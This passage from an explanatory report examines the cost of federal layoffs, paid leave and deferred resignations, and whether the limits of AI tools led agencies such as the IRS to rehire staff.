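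If the department had dismissed everyone in June as planned, the leave would have cost only $8 million to $11 million. The court orders therefore account for much of the expense. But the department chose to pay the employees to stay at home while the case continued, when it could have let them work.

The office lost roughly 180 to 220 person-years of work, assuming that 247 to 299 people were absent for 38 weeks. Adding the value of that work to the cost of the leave would count the same loss twice, because the salaries already roughly measure the work's value.

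From March 11 to September 23, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, so the number waiting grew by about 2,200, although officials said the office had kept up with its workload. The number might have grown even without the cuts. The office dismissed about 90 percent of the complaints it resolved, compared with 81 percent in the 2019–20 school year.

There is no figure for the cost of bringing people back, but it was probably small, since they returned to their old jobs and the department did not have to recruit anyone. GAO also lists costs it could not measure, such as processing the layoffs and handling appeals. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to estimate the full cost, saying the question was moot because the layoffs had been canceled.

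GAO estimates that the layoffs at the education research institute cost at least $19 million, mostly for paid leave and severance. The institute will eventually recover some of that in salaries because its staff is smaller, but the civil rights office ended up with most of the same employees.

Public Citizen estimates that the government paid nearly 140,000 people a total of $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion not to work under the deferred resignation program. If the 14.7 percent whom the Partnership matched with new hires cost the average amount, the government spent roughly $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion on people it then replaced. The real figure is probably lower, because many of the matches were not true replacements.

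### Whether the limits of AI led to rehiring

In the cases described here, officials cited public safety, legal duties, missing skills and mistaken layoffs as reasons to rehire. No agency cited the limits of AI tools.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) came closest to rehiring staff because AI had failed to replace them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that AI would help the agency collect taxes with a smaller budget. According to Brookings, the IRS later wanted 700 of the revenue agents and officers who had taken deferred resignation to return, because it had found skill gaps in tax processing, information technology and customer service. The IRS did not say that an AI tool had failed to fill those gaps.

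The IRS lost 4,566 customer service representatives through deferred resignation and fell short of its goals for replacing them. MeriTalk reported that average telephone hold times in the 2026 filing season were 75 percent longer than the year before. Whatever automation the IRS had did not prevent the longer waits, but that does not show how well its AI tools worked.

Some agencies wanted more AI as they rebuilt. In November 2025 Jim O'Neill, then acting head of the CDC, said HHS was "eager to hire" AI engineers as well as scientists, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Ongoing Overhaul of CDC Adds Risk to Crisis Response*. OPM has also urged agencies to use AI to speed up hiring, according to *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026).

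The lack of complaints about AI is weak evidence that it could do the work of the staff who had been cut. Many of the recalls came in the first half of 2025, before most agencies had given chatbots to large numbers of staff, so those agencies had little experience of AI's limits. Officials who had promoted a tool may also have been reluctant to admit publicly that it had fallen short.
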